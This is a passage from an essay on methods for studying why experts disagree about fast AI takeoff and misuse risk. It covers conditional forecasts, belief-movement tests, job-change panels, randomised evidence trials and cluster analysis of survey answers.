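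Forecasts about misuse show the same split between what models can do and what effect they have. In Epoch AI's review, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expert training. But the rating is the developer's judgement, and a cautious company might raise it before anyone had shown that its models helped novices. Biology experts, who had underestimated AI on the virology test, then expected it to help in the laboratory, but Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit there.

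None of these records can show who is right about the worst outcomes. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, a year without an attack is only about 1.2% more probable under the first estimate. It would take 57 such years to favor the first expert by a factor of two, which is how much a single mathematics contest favored Yudkowsky.

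## Studies that could tell the explanations apart

The results of existing surveys, debates and tournaments usually fit several explanations for why experts disagree, because these weren't designed to find out why. A better study would follow the same experts while something changes, such as their employer or the evidence available to them. Psychologists and economists have already tried two suitable methods on other topics.

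### Holding experts to their promises

An expert who makes a conditional forecast commits in advance to how they would respond to a particular finding. Suppose an organiser asks two experts for the probability of a fast takeoff, using one agreed definition, and for the probability that an outside evaluator will find, by the end of 2027, that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a second leading company. Each expert then says what their takeoff forecast would be with and without that finding.

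| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of the finding | 10% | 50% |
| Promised takeoff forecast if it happens | 14% | 75% |
| Promised takeoff forecast if it does not | 4% | 45% |

Once the outcome is known, the organiser asks for the takeoff forecast again, without reminding anyone of their earlier answers. Suppose the evaluator reports a doubling, and both experts update as they promised. The believer's odds double and the sceptic's roughly triple, so both treated the news as evidence of a fast takeoff. Their odds still differ by a factor of 18, compared with 28.5 before. The remaining gap must come from their starting odds, which could reflect different priors or evidence that only one of them had already seen.

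If the sceptic had instead promised to stay at 5% whatever happened, the organiser would know before the event that the two interpret the same evidence differently. A third possibility is that the sceptic promises 14% but then answers 6%, which is only 17% of the promised movement in log-odds. Perhaps the sceptic looked for reasons to dismiss the finding, or listened to colleagues who did. Asking for the sceptic's estimate once before colleagues have reacted and again afterwards would help to separate these two explanations.

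Other news in the meantime can make a kept promise look broken. If reassuring news had halved the sceptic's odds, keeping the promise would mean answering 7.5%, and an answer of 6% would be close to that. The organiser can reduce this problem by collecting promises shortly before a scheduled announcement, such as the FBI's annual cybercrime figures.

The wording of the event matters too. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released. An expert who had promised to react to a restriction could reasonably have argued either that one had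 occurred or that it hadn't.

McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, ran this test on 1,096 psychologists. They estimated the probability that published findings were real, and some also predicted how their estimates would change depending on the results of large repeat studies. The rest made no predictions, in case predicting a change affected whether people made it. Between a year and 18 months later, everyone saw the actual results.

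| Average probability that a finding was real | Before | Promised | Actual | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the new results should lower confidence | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| When the new results should raise confidence | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs slightly more than they had promised, but less than Bayes' rule required if they fully trusted the new studies. People can therefore keep their promises and still give evidence too little weight. For takeoff, nobody can calculate the last column, because nobody knows how much more likely a given finding would be if a fast takeoff were coming than if it were not.

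Experts may change their views less than they promised even if they don't belong to a camp. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Experts on both sides might therefore change their views less than promised after a dramatic event. It would be stronger evidence of camps if sceptics did this only after alarming news and believers only after reassuring news.

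### Do forecasts move too much or too little?

Another test needs only a series of probabilities from each person. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. They measure two things:

movement = the sum of (new forecast − old forecast)²

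uncertainty = p(1 − p)

For a Bayesian whose prior is correct, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If a forecast changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A Bayesian's future forecasts must average to the present one, so p − q is zero on average, and so is the whole expression.

Suppose an expert gives these five yearly forecasts of a fast takeoff.

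| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | | 0.1600 |
| 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 25% | 0.0100 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 0.0625 | 0.2500 |
| 30% | 0.0400 | 0.2100 |

The total movement is 0.135, but uncertainty has risen by 0.05. The expert has changed their mind repeatedly and ended up less certain, which looks like overreaction. But one series proves little, because movement equals the reduction in uncertainty only on average. Someone forecasting whether two coin tosses will both come up heads should start at 25%, where the uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which matches the initial uncertainty, but even a forecaster who updates perfectly will exceed that figure half the time.

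For a single series that starts at 50% and ends with a known answer, Augenblick and Rabin estimate that a Bayesian's movement would exceed about 1.31 only 5% of the time. An expert would have to swing between 25% and 75% six times to pass that threshold. It is even harder to show that one person has moved too little, since a sceptic who becomes slightly more confident with each uneventful year may be reasoning correctly.

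Researchers therefore have to pool many series. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which takes 300 changes of ten percentage points, or about 37,000 changes from 0.1% to 1%. This makes the test nearly useless for most sceptics' estimates of extinction risk. Asking more people about the same event helps less than it seems to, because they all react to the same news.

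With enough data, excess movement would suggest that experts overreact or follow fashions, while too little would suggest that they cling to their first opinions. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than expected among over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, so some excess among AI experts would be normal. Careless answers also inflate movement. If each answer contains a random error of about five percentage points, the errors add as much movement from one answer to the next as a real change of seven points.

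A wrong prior can also produce excess movement. A sceptic who gives a milestone a 10% chance and then sees it happen has a movement of 0.81 and a fall in uncertainty of only 0.09, even if they reasoned carefully. The test also can't detect missing evidence. Someone who never sees a company's internal data, or refuses to read it, can still pass by responding sensibly to everything else.

### Following people who change jobs

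To separate selection from workplace influence, researchers could recruit doctoral students before they look for jobs and ask them about takeoff and misuse at least twice. They would ask again shortly before each person starts work, then every six months, including after any later move. People who stay at universities would answer the same questions. These are invented results for the average probability of a fast takeoff:

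| | Before the move | One year after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined an AI company | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| Stayed at a university | 25% | 30% | +5 |

The final gap is 25 points. Fifteen existed before anyone moved, so they reflect selection. The other ten appeared afterwards, because the views of those who joined companies changed by ten points more than the views of those who stayed. Attributing these ten points to the workplace assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. That would be false if people apply to companies because they are already becoming more convinced, so the study needs at least two surveys before the job search.

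A change in views after joining a company could still come from evidence or from colleagues and incentives. If evidence is responsible, new employees who gain access to unreleased models should change their views more than those without access, and should keep their new views after leaving. Influence from colleagues should affect employees with and without access, and may fade once they leave. Researchers could also ask about misuse. Watching AI do research provides little evidence about how hard it is to grow a virus, so a newcomer who adopts colleagues' views on both takeoff speed and misuse is probably influenced by more than that evidence. The researchers would need to exclude people who had seen the company's biological tests.

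Such a study may find little to explain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. This seems to conflict with the divide that Field and colleagues found in their interviews. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so forecasts at these leading companies could differ without the difference showing up in the results for industry staff as a whole.

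The main practical difficulty is recruiting enough participants. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 63 people who join companies and 63 who stay to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Comparing employees with and without access to unreleased models would take about the same number in each group. Few existing panels could supply that many people, but the companies hire enough researchers that a study could reach these numbers by recruiting people at university, before they are hired.

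### Giving experts new evidence

An experiment could avoid the problem of people choosing their own evidence. Researchers would ask several hundred experts for their views on takeoff and misuse, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group might see unpublished measurements of how much AI speeds up research at a company. Another might see unpublished results from a new laboratory trial with novices. The third would read something unrelated. Everyone would answer the same questions again immediately afterward and six months later.

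If unequal access to evidence causes the disagreement, company and university researchers who see the same private measurements should move closer together, while those shown unrelated material should stay apart. If different priors cause it, both sides should change their odds by a similar factor. If the two sides interpret evidence differently, one should change its odds much more than the other.

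Measurements of AI research should mainly change takeoff forecasts, and a laboratory trial should mainly change misuse forecasts. If either one changes both forecasts by similar amounts, participants may be relying on a general feeling about AI. Some participants may also think faster progress itself increases misuse, so the study should ask for separate misuse forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress.

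Field's reading trial ended the day it began, but a later follow-up would show which changes in people's views last. People may return to their old views because they forget the evidence, or because colleagues argue them out of their new ones. To separate these causes, researchers could show the evidence to one person in some research groups and to everyone in others. If the changes last only when the whole group has seen the evidence, colleagues probably matter.

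A follow-up needs about 89 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, if earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7. More than a quarter of McDiarmid's original participants did not accept the invitation to return, so an AI study with similar losses would need to start with about 360 people.

Experts also talk to each other, and important results rarely stay private for six months. Once the other groups learn of the results, the study can measure only the effect of hearing them earlier. Withholding evidence of a serious danger to keep the groups separate would be hard to justify.

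LEAP may contain an accidental version of this experiment. When its eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The institute could compare answers given before and after that date. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because people who answer late may differ from those who answer early.

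### A test for distinct groups

None of these designs shows whether experts form separate groups at all. To find out, researchers need to ask each expert many questions about both takeoff and misuse, then compare two statistical models of the answers. One model places each expert on a single continuous scale and predicts all their answers from that position. The other assigns each expert to one of several clusters, each with its own typical answers.

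As in Field's survey, correlations alone can't decide between the explanations, so researchers have to look at how people's answers are distributed. Combining questions makes clusters easier to see. If two camps differ by one standard deviation on each of nine questions, they overlap heavily on every question. If the differences between members of the same camp are unrelated from one question to the next, averaging the nine answers shrinks the spread within each camp by a factor of three. The camps are then three standard deviations apart, with a clear gap in the middle.

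More clusters will almost always fit the data better, even if the groups are not real, so a fair comparison has to penalise complexity. One common measure is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of people and L is the probability of the observed answers under the model. Lower scores are better. With 300 people and ten questions, a simple continuous model estimates 30 quantities, a two-cluster model estimates 31 and a three-cluster model estimates 42. The three-cluster model therefore scores better than the continuous model only if its ln(L) is higher by more than about 34.

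Researchers should also compare how well the two models predict the answers of people left out of the fitting. This comparison can still mislead if opinions lie on a lopsided spectrum. If most experts are mildly worried and a few extremely worried, a cluster model may fit better than a scale that assumes a bell curve. Researchers should therefore try scales that assume other distributions, analyse probabilities as log-odds, and check whether the clusters still appear after both changes. Repeating the analysis a year later would show whether the same people remain in the same clusters.

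### What existing panels could do now

LEAP could run some of these studies with little extra work.

| Study | What LEAP could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Promised updates | Compare members' 2026 forecasts for slow and rapid progress with their forecasts after 2030 | A long wait, and possible disagreement about which scenario came true |
| Movement and uncertainty | Repeat several yes-or-no questions every few months | It has reported only one repeated question so far |
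| Job changes | Ask members every year where they work | Too few members at leading companies |
| New evidence | Randomly vary the background information it shows with each question | Too few members for several groups and a long follow-up |
| Distinct groups | Analyse the individual answers it already has | Few questions about takeoff itself |

After 2030, the institute could also follow up with the participants in its 2023 debate, since it knows what each promised. With so few people, the study could find striking individual cases but not measure how common they are.

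*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests LEAP's repeated questions may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. However, many of the panel's questions are about quantities, and for those Augenblick and Rabin's test also requires a measure of each person's uncertainty. The ranges LEAP collects would allow an approximate version of the test.

The panel's respondents also weren't representative of the experts it invited. About 18% of those invited worked at top AI companies, compared with 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. LEAP gives more weight to underrepresented groups when it calculates averages, but weighting doesn't add people to a study of job changes. The panel also accepted recommendations from people it had already invited, so a cluster of friends with similar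 opinions could reflect recruitment more than the field.

LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, but the number completing one fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. It fell by only 4% between the second and the third, so the remaining members may be fairly committed. Some people also skip a survey and return later. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) addresses such absences in the European Central Bank's survey of inflation forecasters. It estimates what absent members would have predicted, based on how their forecasts relate to other people's. A similar method could stop absences from distorting LEAP's averages. But it can't show whether someone changed their mind after leaving, and experts who abandon their camp may be among the most likely to stop answering.

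Anonymity is hardest to protect in the study of job changes. If a published record shows that a virologist left Anthropic for a university in March, colleagues can probably identify the person even without a name. An independent organisation could keep the records and publish only group results. This would make it harder for other researchers to check the analysis, but without that protection, employees may give the answers they think their employer would like.
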